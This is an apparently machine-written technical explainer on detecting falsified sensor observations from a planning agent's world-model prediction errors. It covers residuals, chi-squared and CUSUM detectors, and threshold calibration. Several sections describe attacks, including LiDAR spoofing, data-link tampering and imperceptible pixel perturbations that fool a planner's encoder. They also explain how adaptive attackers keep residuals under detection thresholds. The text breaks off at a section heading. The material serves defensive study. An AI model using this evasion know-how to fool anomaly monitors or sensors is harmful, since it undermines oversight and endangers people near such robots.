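# Using a world model's prediction errors to detect falsified observations

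## What does a planning agent predict, and how can its observations be falsified?

A planning agent simulates the outcomes of possible actions before choosing one. It runs the simulation in a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and the agent's action. Researchers have used world models to control physical robots, to forecast where traffic will be around a self-driving car, and to play games.

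A planning agent predicts what its sensors will report next, so it can compare the prediction with the actual report. The difference is called the residual. A large residual may mean that an observation has been falsified, which means that someone has deliberately altered a sensor input so that it misreports the world. It may also mean that a sensor has broken, the world has changed, or the model was poor to begin with. An alarm based on the residual has to tell these causes apart, and it also has to deal with attackers who choose false readings that keep the residual small.

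### One cycle of planning

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, describes a general planning cycle. A perception module estimates the current state, s[0], from sensor signals, and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action, using each prediction as the starting point for the next, so s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). A cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores. The actor revises the sequence repeatedly until the total is low. The agent then carries out only the first action or the first few, observes again, and starts over. Control engineers call this loop model-predictive control. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) points out a key difference from the control engineers' version, which is that the agent has learned its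 world model from data.

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built a small working planner of this type, with about 15 million parameters. Its encoder compresses each camera frame o[t] into a latent state z[t], a vector of 192 numbers, and its predictor forecasts the next latent state from z[t] and the action. The user specifies the task with a picture of the desired outcome, which the planner also encodes. It scores each plan by the squared distance between the latent state predicted at the end of the plan and the latent state of the goal, where lower is better. On a benchmark called Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the standard setup samples 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the best ones, samples again around them, and does this for 30 rounds. Prediction errors accumulate over long simulations, so the agent keeps its plan accurate by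 replanning from a fresh camera frame every few actions. Each new plan therefore depends on an image the agent cannot independently check.

LeCun's design also includes cost terms for safety. Part of the cost module is hard-wired, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things this part penalises. LeCun (2023) called the approach "objective-driven AI" in slides for a talk at MIT, and his talks separate a task objective from guardrail objectives, which implement the safety constraints. This is appealing because a plan that breaks a constraint scores badly however well it serves the task. LeCun wants the hard-wired part to be closed to both learning and outside modification, to stop behaviour from drifting.

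Immutability protects the cost function but not its input, which is either "the current state of the world, produced by the perception module", in LeCun's words, or a future state that the world model predicts from it. Suppose a guardrail penalises any state in which a robot comes within two metres of a person. The person is one metre away, but an altered camera frame causes the encoder to produce a latent state that places them five metres away. The guardrail then returns zero and the planner accepts the path, even though the cost module is working correctly. The same thing can happen without an attacker. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot approaching an obstacle that it cannot fully see. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may take it, leaving the robot too little time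 to stop.

LeCun's paper offers a starting point for a remedy. LeCun writes that common sense lets an animal dismiss interpretations of an ambiguous percept that conflict with its internal world model, and also pay special attention, because the conflict may signal danger. The residual, or prediction error, is a way to compute that conflict.

### The residual

Write ô[t+1] for the observation that the model predicts and ẑ[t+1] for the latent state that it predicts. There are then two versions of the residual:

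- in raw sensor units: o[t+1] − ô[t+1]
- in latent space: Enc(o[t+1]) − ẑ[t+1]

The surprise is the length of the latent residual, ‖Enc(o[t+1]) − ẑ[t+1]‖, a single number that can serve as an anomaly score. An agent can compute a residual only in a space where its model makes predictions. LeWorldModel never reconstructs pixels, so it has only a latent residual for its camera. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a planner that moves a ball and predicts both the next latent state and the ball's next proprioceptive reading (a measurement of its own physical state). The planner's developers compare the predicted reading with the observed one, so the planner has a residual in each space.

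Computing surprise adds only a subtraction, because the planner has already predicted the result of the action it carries out and must encode the next frame anyway to replan. It also needs no extra training, because the loss that Maes and colleagues minimise to train the predictor is the squared surprise, averaged over recorded data. However, an agent that carries out several actions between plans must also encode the frames in between to get a residual at every step. An input that the model never predicts, such as the goal picture, has no residual.

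Now let someone replace the true observation o with a false one, õ. The raw residual that the agent computes splits into two parts (dropping the time index):

õ − ô = (õ − o) + (o − ô)

The first bracket is the tampering and the second is ordinary prediction error. The agent can compute only their sum, so a detector, the rule that turns residuals into an alarm, needs a threshold to separate tampering from ordinary prediction error. An attacker can tamper as much as they like provided the sum looks ordinary, and one who can compute ô could try sending it in place of the true observation. Because ô is also computed from the previous observation, a falsification that lasts for many steps changes both the observation the agent receives and the prediction it is compared with.

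Control engineers were testing residuals for signs of equipment failure in the 1970s, long before learned world models existed. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) covers statistical tests on "filter innovations", the differences between each measurement and a tracking filter's forecast. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, treated residual-based methods as one of two main classes, the other being methods that run several filters side by side. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, took a filter from this literature and examined how it performs when the anomaly is an attack. Their residual is r = V(ỹ − ŷ), where ỹ is the measurement that reaches the controller, ŷ is the filter's estimate of it and V is a weighting matrix. The filter predicts with known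 linear equations, whereas a planning agent uses a trained network. The larger difference is between faults and attacks, because an attacker can adjust the readings to avoid detection.

### Where false observations enter

Attackers can manipulate the physical signal that a sensor measures. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of sensor hardware, that sensors often respond to stimuli their designers never intended. For instance, ultrasound or a modulated laser beam can make a microphone record a voice. An attacker can use such effects to overwhelm a sensor with noise (jamming) or to make it output plausible but wrong measurements (spoofing). Counterfeit satellite signals can spoof a GPS receiver.

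Attacks on LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, are well studied. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describe how an attacker can inject pulses to fabricate a car ahead and trigger needless braking. Researchers have shown that this is feasible on certain hardware, but an attacker controls a limited number of points within a narrow angle, and placing a false object closer than five metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detection software. Zhang and colleagues consider it more practical to fabricate a moving car at medium range, frame after frame. The vehicle's tracking software follows the false car, the prediction module extrapolates its motion into a conflict close by, and the planner brakes hard. The attacker thus uses the vehicle's own forecast to bring the false car closer than injected pulses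 alone easily could.

Falsification can also happen on the data link, after a sensor has measured correctly. Teixeira and colleagues note that industrial control systems commonly send measurements over unprotected channels. One of their examples is Stuxnet, malware that could record and manipulate data inside an industrial control network. In another, someone pumped water out of an irrigation system while corrupting the water-level measurements to hide the withdrawal.

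The third route exploits the encoder. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked LeWorldModel on Push-T by changing each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. They rendered a copy of the scene with the block moved by 17 pixels and encoded it. They then used gradients through the encoder to search for a small change to the real frame that would produce nearly the same latent state. A separate network, trained on clean images to read the block's position from the latent state, put the block nearer to the fake position than to the true one in 73% of scenes. When they altered the live camera frames in this way, the planner's success rate fell from 87% to 35%, whereas random noise of twice the strength did no harm.

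This attack shows why it matters whether the residual is computed in pixels or in latent space. The tampering barely changes the pixels, but faking the block's position requires shifting the latent state by 7 to 18 units. Two unrelated scenes are typically about 20 units apart, and random noise moves the latent state by less than half a unit. A check on raw pixels could easily miss the tampering. A latent residual can also miss a large change in pixels, because it leaves out whatever the encoder discards. Bhosikar and colleagues worked on digital images, so a real attacker would still need access somewhere between the camera and the encoder.

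### Faults, real changes and attacks

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of anomaly that can cause a large residual. A sensory anomaly, such as a smudged lens or a camera glitch, changes an agent's observations but not the dynamics of the environment. A semantic anomaly changes the dynamics, as when experimenters alter gravity in a simulator. A falsified observation is a sensory anomaly that someone has caused on purpose. A decoy car parked on the road is not a falsified observation, because the sensors report it correctly.

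The residual alone does not distinguish a falsified observation from a true one that the model failed to predict. A car braking on ice travels further than its model predicts, so a true position reading produces a residual. A spoofed position can produce the same residual. On ice, the agent should believe the sensor and doubt the model, but under spoofing it should doubt the sensor, and the model's prediction may be the best information it has.

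The irrigation case combines both anomalies. Pumping out water changes how the water level behaves, so accurate measurements would drift away from the prediction and the residual would grow. The falsified measurements hide that growth, which could otherwise trigger the alarm. A small residual is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, at least where an attacker controls the readings.

### What an attacker may know

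How much of this an attacker can do depends on their knowledge and access. Teixeira and colleagues describe attackers by their prior knowledge of the system, the data they can read during the attack, and the channels they can alter. For a planning agent, four pieces of information matter most.

An attacker who knows the world model can compute what the agent predicts. Developers share trained models publicly, so this knowledge can be easy to get. Bhosikar and colleagues needed only the published encoder weights, not the predictor or the planner. An attacker who also knows the detector can work out how large a deviation will pass without an alarm, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. The prediction depends on the agent's actions, so an attacker who has the model but cannot see the actions has to guess part of the prediction. Finally, an attacker needs the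 true state to know what to hide. Bhosikar and colleagues used the true state to render their fake scenes, and they expect that an outsider could estimate it from the camera images.

Few attackers will have all four. Teixeira and colleagues place the covert attack at the most demanding extreme, since it requires complete knowledge of the plant, the controller and the detector, and access to every sensor and actuator channel. A replay attack requires no model, only the ability to record genuine sensor data and play it back later. The attackers in the hardware studies that Xiao and colleagues reviewed mostly fall between these two. They have examined an identical device or read its documentation, but they cannot physically touch the victim's sensor, and they judge their success from indirect signs such as an indicator light or a change in the system's behaviour. A detector that a covert attacker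 can defeat may still catch an attacker who has only examined an identical sensor.

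## How is a prediction error turned into an alarm?

To build a detector, designers measure the residual's normal spread, choose a threshold, and decide whether to judge each step alone or combine several. Control engineers can calculate all of this in advance if the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). A learned world model usually meets neither condition, so its designers estimate the same quantities from recordings of clean operation.

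### Scaling the residual

An error of 10 cm is large for a sensor that is accurate to a centimetre and unremarkable for one that is accurate to a metre, so the detector should compare each error with its usual size. If an agent has several sensors, the residual is a vector r. Its covariance matrix Σ records how much each error normally varies and how the errors vary together. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, combine the two into one number:

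q = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

With a single sensor, q is r²/σ², the square of the number of standard deviations between the reading and the prediction. On clean data, q averages m, the number of sensors, whatever the sensors' units.

Murguia and Ruths calculate Σ from known noise levels, but the designer of a learned model has to estimate it. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a small network on clean episodes of simulated control tasks to predict the change in state from the current state and action. They then estimated the covariance of its errors. The score they finally recommended is the negative log-likelihood of the observed change, which for Gaussian errors is half of q plus a constant.

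The covariance Σ gets harder to estimate as the vector grows. For a latent state of 192 numbers, like LeWorldModel's, Σ has 18,528 distinct entries. Mittag and colleagues used a simple video game whose observations held about 1,600 binary pixel values. They compressed these to 128 numbers with a fixed random projection, partly so that their clean episodes would be enough to estimate the covariance.

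### Testing one step at a time

If the errors are Gaussian, q follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. The chi-squared detector fires whenever q exceeds a threshold α. The designer picks a false-alarm rate A, the share of clean steps on which the detector may fire, and sets α to the value that a clean q exceeds with probability A. For one sensor and a rate of 0.27%, α is 9, which means the detector fires when the error exceeds three standard deviations in either direction. For two sensors at the same rate, α is 11.8.

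If the false alarm rate is A per step, the average wait for a false alarm is 1/A steps (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017, *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*). A higher threshold lengthens the wait but never eliminates false alarms. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a clean system will sometimes exceed any threshold (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017, *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*).

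Here is an invented example, as an illustration. A robot holds its lane according to

x' = x + u + w and y = x + v

where x is its sideways position in metres, u is its steering correction and y is its position reading. The disturbance w has a variance of 0.005 m² and the sensor noise v has a variance of 0.01 m². The robot uses a Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear systems, which predicts each reading and then corrects its position estimate by a fraction of the residual. This fraction is the gain. With these variances the predicted position is exactly as uncertain as the sensor (0.01 m² each), so the gain is 0.5. The residual contains both errors, which gives it a variance of 0.02 m² and a standard deviation of 0.14 m.

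A threshold of three standard deviations is then 0.42 m. Clean noise exceeds it on about one step in 370, so at 10 readings a second the robot gets a false alarm about every 37 seconds. If someone shifts the position reading by 2 m, the residual jumps to 14 standard deviations, far more than noise would produce.

At each step, the filter moves its estimate halfway towards the false reading, so the average residual falls to 1 m at the next step, then to 0.5 m and 0.25 m. By the fourth reading, the residual is back under the threshold and the position estimate is almost 2 m wrong. The agent gets about 0.3 seconds of alarms to act on. An attacker who knew the threshold would choose a gentler shift.

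### Adding up evidence

A steady shift of one standard deviation (14 cm in the lane example) rarely triggers a three-sigma test, but it raises the average of q from 1 to 2, which becomes obvious over many steps. Tunga and colleagues describe a windowed chi-squared detector that adds up q over the last ℓ steps. On clean data the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with mℓ degrees of freedom, so the designer can still calculate the threshold. For one sensor, ten steps and a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, the threshold is 26.9, or about 2.7 per step, compared with 9 for the three-sigma test on a single step. A steady shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the average sum to this threshold.

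CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, has no fixed window. It keeps a running total S and updates it at every step:

S[t] = max(0, S[t−1] + q[t] − c)

The detector fires when S passes a threshold τ, and then S restarts from zero. The allowance c stops S from growing on clean data. Because q is never negative and averages m, c has to be larger than m. With a smaller c, S climbs until it causes a false alarm, however high τ is. In the lane example, an allowance of 1.5 lowers S by 0.5 per step on average on clean data, and a steady shift of one standard deviation raises it by 0.5 per step. According to Tunga and colleagues, detection is tightest when c is close to m. No simple formula gives τ, so Murguia and Ruths approximate it numerically. With a learned model, a designer can raise τ until clean recordings produce few enough alarms.

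Accumulating evidence over several steps can improve detection, but it delays the alarm. Mittag and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random clean one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for medium-strength anomalies, but it also raised the average delay before an alarm from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Four extra steps matter little to a slow industrial process, but at 10 readings a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 8 m in that time.

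Squaring the residual also discards its sign. Suppose the lane robot's residual is +5 cm at 20 steps in a row. Each q is only about 0.13, which is well below average. But clean noise would give 20 residuals the same sign only about once in half a million tries. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) describes a monitor for such patterns. For each sensor, it ranks the recent residuals by size and compares the total rank of the positive ones with that of the negative ones. The two totals should be similar on clean data. A second test counts how often the sequence switches between rising and falling, because too many or too few switches suggest that the sequence is not random. Neither test limits the size of an error, so Bonczek and colleagues run them alongside a conventional detector.

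### Setting the threshold from clean data

The chi-squared formula gives the wrong false-alarm rate if large errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution implies. The usual alternative is to score clean recordings and set the threshold at a high percentile of their scores. Mittag and colleagues used the 95th percentile, and their detectors fired on about 5% of new clean steps. For each trained agent, they used 30 clean episodes to fit the detector, 20 to learn its normal profile, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for testing. Using separate episodes is important because a network's errors tend to be smaller on its training data, so a threshold set on that data would be too low.

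A false-alarm rate that looks small per step can be large per episode. If the detector fires on 0.27% of clean steps, independently, then 74% of clean 500-step episodes contain at least one false alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) addresses this by recording the highest score in each clean episode and setting the threshold from those maxima. This approach comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to bound error rates without assuming a particular distribution.

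*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) sets an alarm threshold for a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables. The threshold was meant to pass at least 85% of clean runs. Across 32 random splits of the data, it passed about 88% on average, but with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points.

Only seven clean runs were available for setting each threshold, which limits the false-alarm rate that any method of this kind can guarantee. If eight clean runs are interchangeable, the last has a one-in-eight chance of scoring highest, so even a threshold set at the highest score from seven runs allows a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. Guaranteeing a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 episodes would take 999 clean episodes. The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, and Ward and colleagues list hardware wear,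 sensor drift and changes in the environment as likely causes. It also doesn't limit how many attacks the detector will miss.

A fixed threshold works poorly when some parts of a task are harder to predict than others. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) monitored a simulated robot arm that picks up a ball and holds it in place. The world model's prediction error peaked at about 1.5 during the normal pick-up and dropped to about 0.4 while the arm held the ball. When they then tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint, the error rose to only about 1.0. A fixed threshold low enough to catch this fault would also have raised an alarm during the normal pick-up.

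*Foresight* (2026), which covers failure detection for robot arms, uses a threshold that changes over the episode:

threshold[t] = μ[t] + k σ[t]

Here μ[t] and σ[t] are the mean and spread of the scores at step t across successful runs. To choose k, the designer finds the largest value of (score − μ[t]) / σ[t] in each held-out run and sets k to a high percentile of those values. In the tests by Mittag and colleagues, calibrating each timestep separately instead of the whole episode together raised AUROC by only 0.009 but brought alarms forward by about 16 steps. The method needs episodes that line up in time, so it suits a robot arm repeating one task better than a car on an open road, where the designer would have to make the threshold depend on something else, such as speed or traffic.

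### What a false observation adds to the residual

Whether a falsification passes these thresholds depends on how much of it reaches the residual. Write the world model as f, so that ô[t+1] = f(o[t], a[t]). An attacker adds a small falsification b[t] to the observation at step t and b[t+1] at the next step. The agent now predicts from a false starting point. For small b, the prediction changes by about J b[t], where J is the derivative of the model's prediction with respect to the state:

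f(o[t] + b[t], a[t]) ≈ f(o[t], a[t]) + J b[t]

Subtracting this from the false observation o[t+1] + b[t+1] gives the residual:

residual ≈ ordinary prediction error + b[t+1] − J b[t]

The false observation may also change which action the agent chooses. That does not add to the residual, because the model knows the action.

At the first false step b[t] is still zero, so the whole of b[t+1] appears in the residual and a sudden change is visible. After that, the residual shows only the part of the falsification that departs from the model's own dynamics. In the lane example J is 1, because an error in position carries over unchanged to the next step. A constant 2 m offset therefore contributes 2 − 1 × 2 = 0 and disappears after its first step. It remained visible with the Kalman filter for a few steps longer because the filter corrects its estimate only halfway each time. More generally, a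 constant bias disappears after its first step if the dynamics carry it forward unchanged, meaning that J b = b.

Other quantities are harder to falsify with a constant offset. If a quantity decays by 10% per step, J is 0.9 and a tenth of a constant bias remains in every residual. Similarly, if a model tracks position and speed at 10 steps a second and someone adds 1 m/s to the speed reading alone, the model predicts that the robot will travel 10 cm further at each step than the position reading shows. That error is too small for a single-step test to detect with the lane robot's noise, but it has the same sign at every step, so accumulating tests and sign tests can detect it.

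The same formula applies in latent space if b is the shift in the latent state. The formula is only an approximation, and a neural network's J varies from state to state, so a large falsification can leave a residual that the formula does not predict.

### Predicting one step or many

An agent can also compare an observation with a forecast made n steps earlier. If J is constant, the falsification adds b[t+n] − Jⁿ b[t] to the prediction error. A forecast that started before the attack uses no false data, so a constant offset in the lane example appears in full in the error for n steps instead of one.

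Longer forecasts also make slow drift easier to see. Suppose the false reading in the lane example drifts sideways by 2 cm per step. With the Kalman filter, the average one-step residual settles at 4 cm, or 0.28 standard deviations. A 20-step forecast is off by 42 cm. Its normal standard deviation is also larger, at 34 cm, because disturbances have longer to build up, but the error is still 1.2 standard deviations. A learned model's own errors also compound over a long forecast, so longer forecasts may help it less.

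*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) compared prediction horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps on seven simulated control tasks. Averaged over all types of anomaly, the three performed about equally well. Longer horizons clearly helped with slow sensor drift, while a single step was better for a sensor that suddenly dropped to zero, because long forecasts spread the change over time. Longer horizons also raised alarms later, typically by about the length of the horizon.

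Domberg and Schildbach average the error over a 16-step forecast, so each score is complete only after those 16 steps. Their forecast uses actions the agent imagines in advance. If the agent then acts differently, the observations will differ from the forecast even when the model is accurate. An agent that replans often could avoid this by rerunning the forecast with the actions it took. Running a one-step and a long-horizon detector together would catch both sudden changes and drift, but it would also produce false alarms from both.

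### Sensor units or latent space

A residual in sensor units is easy to interpret because an engineer can compare it with the sensor's specification. A detector that monitors each sensor separately, like that of Bonczek and colleagues, also shows which sensor is behaving oddly. Averaging over sensors loses this information. Domberg and Schildbach found that some changes to the environment were indistinguishable from noise in the average error, even though individual variables often showed them clearly. They also warn that pixel-by-pixel differences between camera images may not match what matters visually.

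A latent residual avoids pixel comparisons and needs no decoder, but it has no physical units. A shift like the one in the LeWorldModel attack is large or small only relative to the model's prediction errors on clean frames, which differ between models. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) therefore uses ratios to compare LeWorldModel with the newer Fork-JEPA. On a navigation task, a teleporting object produced 1.3 times as much surprise as a recoloured one in LeWorldModel, and 7.5 times as much in Fork-JEPA. The alarm threshold has to be calibrated separately for each model, and again whenever the encoder is retrained.

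*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) and *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) both measure surprise by squared error instead of length. Squaring does not change which steps rank as most surprising, but it gives large errors more weight in a running sum. Neither squared error nor length accounts for latent dimensions that are always hard to predict. Dividing by the covariance, as in q, accounts for them if there is enough clean data to estimate the covariance.

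### One model or an ensemble

An ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task, can help to identify residuals that are large only because the training data held too few similar cases. As *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains, its members often disagree more where training data are thin. If each member also predicts its own error variance, the designer can calculate a total variance for every step:

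total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of their mean predictions

Dividing the squared residual by this total makes the detector tolerate larger prediction errors in unfamiliar situations. This reduces false alarms there, but it also lets an attacker alter observations more without triggering an alarm.

Danesh and Fern found that an ensemble of five models beat a single model on all seven of their tasks, raising one-step AUROC by between 0.03 and 0.08. Mittag and colleagues found a smaller benefit. In their tests, which mostly involved corrupted sensor readings, the prediction error of a probabilistic ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.911 for a plain single network, and took about 350 times as long to compute. Their own detector reached 0.958 with two small networks, and a version with one was not significantly worse. They describe per-timestep calibration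 and averaging only for their own detectors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using an ensemble. It does suggest that a designer should try calibration and averaging first, since they take much less computation than an ensemble.

Uncertainty can also serve as the alarm score itself. Ward and colleagues trained a single world model that outputs a standard deviation for each part of its latent prediction. On average, a threshold on these standard deviations caught 95% of failures, compared with 88% for a threshold on the prediction error. They think thresholding the error missed more failures because a prediction can be close to the truth by luck even when the situation is unlike anything in the training data. The test set had only nine failures, mostly dropped cables, and seven clean runs.

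This result may not carry over to falsified observations. The model computes its uncertainty, like the disagreement between ensemble members, from past observations and actions, before the next observation arrives. Suppose that false readings shift a robot's reported position 2 m to the left on an ordinary stretch of road. The new position is familiar, so the uncertainty may stay low throughout, while the residual jumps at the first false reading. Uncertainty is more useful for interpreting a residual than for replacing it, because a large error is more suspicious when the model's uncertainty was low.

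### Why rare attacks make false alarms costly

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let p be the share of steps that are under attack, D the share of those on which the detector fires, and A the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

p D / (p D + (1 − p) A)

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated what share of alarms would be genuine on a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine. For two thirds of alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Better detection barely helps, because the share of genuine alarms depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Axelsson expected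 that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

The problem is worse for the lane robot, which takes 10 readings a second, or 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. A false-alarm rate of 0.27% gives about 778 false alarms per shift. If one shift in 1,000 contains an attack, operators see roughly 778,000 false alarms for every attack. Danesh and Fern measured far higher false-alarm rates for their learned models, around 10% of clean steps, and called for improvements by orders of magnitude.

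In theory, a higher threshold solves this. To get only one false alarm per 1,000 shifts, the lane robot needs a false-alarm rate of about 3.5 in a billion per reading. If the noise is exactly Gaussian, a threshold of 5.9 standard deviations, or 0.83 m, achieves that rate, and a sudden 2 m jump would still exceed it. This calculation is unreliable for a learned model, because the model's largest errors come from unusual situations that a Gaussian curve fitted to ordinary errors does not describe. Checking the rate directly would take well over 1,000 shifts of clean recordings.

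The higher threshold also doubles the error that an attacker can cause at a single step without an alarm. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes comparing detectors on this trade-off by plotting the average time between false alarms against the damage that an undetected attacker can do. The better detector allows less damage for the same number of false alarms.

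## Does prediction error rise when something is wrong, and only then?

A threshold on prediction error can detect false observations only if they produce larger errors than true ones. In experiments, an abrupt change to a robot or its surroundings usually raises the error, sometimes by a lot. However, world models can also make large errors when nothing is wrong. In one test, an error threshold flagged more than two thirds of ordinary video clips.

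### When the robot or its surroundings change

DreamerV3 trains a world model together with a policy, a network that picks each action directly. Developers normally discard the world model once training ends, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running. At every step it forecast the next 16 observations and rewards, and they compared these forecasts with what happened. Unlike a planning agent, a DreamerV3 agent does not search through plans as it runs, but its prediction error is the same quantity.

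In one of Domberg and Schildbach's simulations, a two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps with a smoothed prediction error of 2 or less. They then raised gravity by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees and kept trying to stand, and the error rose each time it fell. The error was clear in the height of the torso but not in the horizontal position of the right foot. In their robot-arm test, they tripled the elbow's gear ratio, and the elbow's rotation speed differed most from the forecast. The fingertip readings also differed, because the ball was bouncing around inside the gripper. The base and wrist readings barely changed.

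They also flew a 600-gram quadcopter around the corners of a small square. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden push raised it above 0.5. In the real flight, they hit the drone with a broomstick, which produced a clear peak above a noisier baseline. Both errors fell back once the drone steadied. One reading, vertical speed, lagged behind its prediction throughout the real flight, probably because the real drone climbs more slowly than the simulated one.

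These demonstrations on single runs show that the error can rise, but not how often it would or how many false alarms a given threshold would cause.

Benchmarks of a detector called PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) give a better idea of the rates. Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM in 2023, and *DEEDEE* still called it the state of the art in 2025. It trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and each network outputs a Gaussian distribution instead of a single value. In the version that *OOD-RL-Bench* describes, PEDM draws candidate next states from every network's distribution. The anomaly score is the distance from the observed state to the nearest candidate, and the threshold is the highest score on held-out clean data. When the predictions are uncertain, the candidates are widely scattered and one is likely to land near the observation,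 so PEDM tolerates larger errors.

Nasvytis and colleagues tested PEDM on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm. They altered the agent's actions, changed the mass of a body part or applied an outside force. PEDM's AUROC ranged from 0.56, which is close to guessing, to a perfect 1.0, depending on the scenario. They also built a CUSUM version, which raised the alarm on the pole task within about three steps in every scenario where plain PEDM had an AUROC of 0.9 or more. On the arm task it usually took more than 190 steps, even in three scenarios where plain PEDM had an AUROC of at least 0.95. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still be slow to raise an alarm at the threshold its designer picks.

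Few researchers have repeated such tests often enough on real hardware to measure detection rates. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis et al., 2026) reports 240 runs of a robotic crane with five human operators. In 80 runs nothing went wrong. In 40, something struck the payload or its cable, and in the other 120, one of the three motors slowed to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. A normal run counted as correct only if it caused no alarm, and an anomalous run only if an alarm came during the anomaly.

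They trained their world model only on simulated cranes. They divided each prediction error by the model's predicted standard deviation and averaged the results over 20 steps, or one second. They then scaled this average by its normal mean and covariance, much as the q statistic does. They measured success by average precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over levels of sensitivity. Random scores achieved 0.17.

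Sensor quality made a large difference. The prediction error of a world model like DreamerV3's scored 0.86 when motion-capture equipment measured the crane's position, but 0.53 with only external cameras. Noisy position estimates spread out the errors on normal runs, so an anomaly of the same size stands out less.

Beddow and colleagues recovered much of this loss by adding a second signal. A separate network estimates the crane's current physical properties, such as the strength of each motor, from the last 64 steps. The system raises an alarm if either the estimate or the prediction error moves too far from normal. The two signals combined scored 0.93 with motion capture and 0.77 with cameras. The prediction error caught most of the collisions, while the estimate caught more of the mild motor faults. With cameras alone, the estimate identified the faulty motor in 88% of cases.

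Beddow and colleagues' world model normally predicts how a healthy crane would behave. When they instead gave it the latest estimate of the crane's properties, the average precision of the prediction error fell from 0.90 to 0.81 with motion capture, probably because the model began to predict the faulty behaviour and so the fault produced smaller errors. A model that keeps adjusting to recent observations might adapt to false ones in the same way.

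### Objects that jump or change colour

LeWorldModel is a more direct test case because it works from images. It is the small planner that Bhosikar and colleagues attacked with nearly invisible changes to its camera frames. Its encoder, which has about 5 million parameters, is a vision transformer, a network that divides a frame of 224 × 224 pixels into patches and combines information from all of them. The predictor is a second transformer with about 10 million parameters. On Push-T, it takes the last three latent states and the actions, and predicts the latent state for the next frame, five actions later.

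Maes and colleagues train both networks together, and this creates a risk called collapse. An encoder that gave every frame the same latent state would make prediction trivially easy. It would also make the detector useless, because surprise would be zero for every frame, true or false. They prevent this by adding a second term to the training loss:

loss = squared surprise + λ × (departure of the latent states from a Gaussian)

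The second term pushes the latent states to spread out equally in all directions, which they cannot do if they are all the same. Maes and colleagues set λ, the only setting that needs much tuning, to 0.1.

Researchers tested whether surprise responds to violations of physics by running three versions of the same episode. In the first, nothing unusual happened. In the second, an object abruptly changed colour, and in the third, one or more objects jumped to a random position. They used a two-room navigation task, Push-T, and a task where a robot arm moves a cube. The jump produced a pronounced spike in surprise, and the increase was statistically significant in all three tasks. The colour change had a weaker effect, which was not significant.

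A designer would want this pattern from an alarm, but the other two world models they tested did not show it. In the navigation task and Push-T, both colour changes and jumps significantly raised the surprise of PLDM, which also learns its encoder from scratch, and of DINO-WM, which uses an encoder that other researchers had trained on a large collection of images. With the robot arm, neither the jump nor the colour change raised DINO-WM's surprise significantly, and PLDM's response was weak and inconsistent. A detector's ability to catch a displaced object therefore depends on its world model, and a designer has to test this for each model and task.

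### Altering the observation instead of the world

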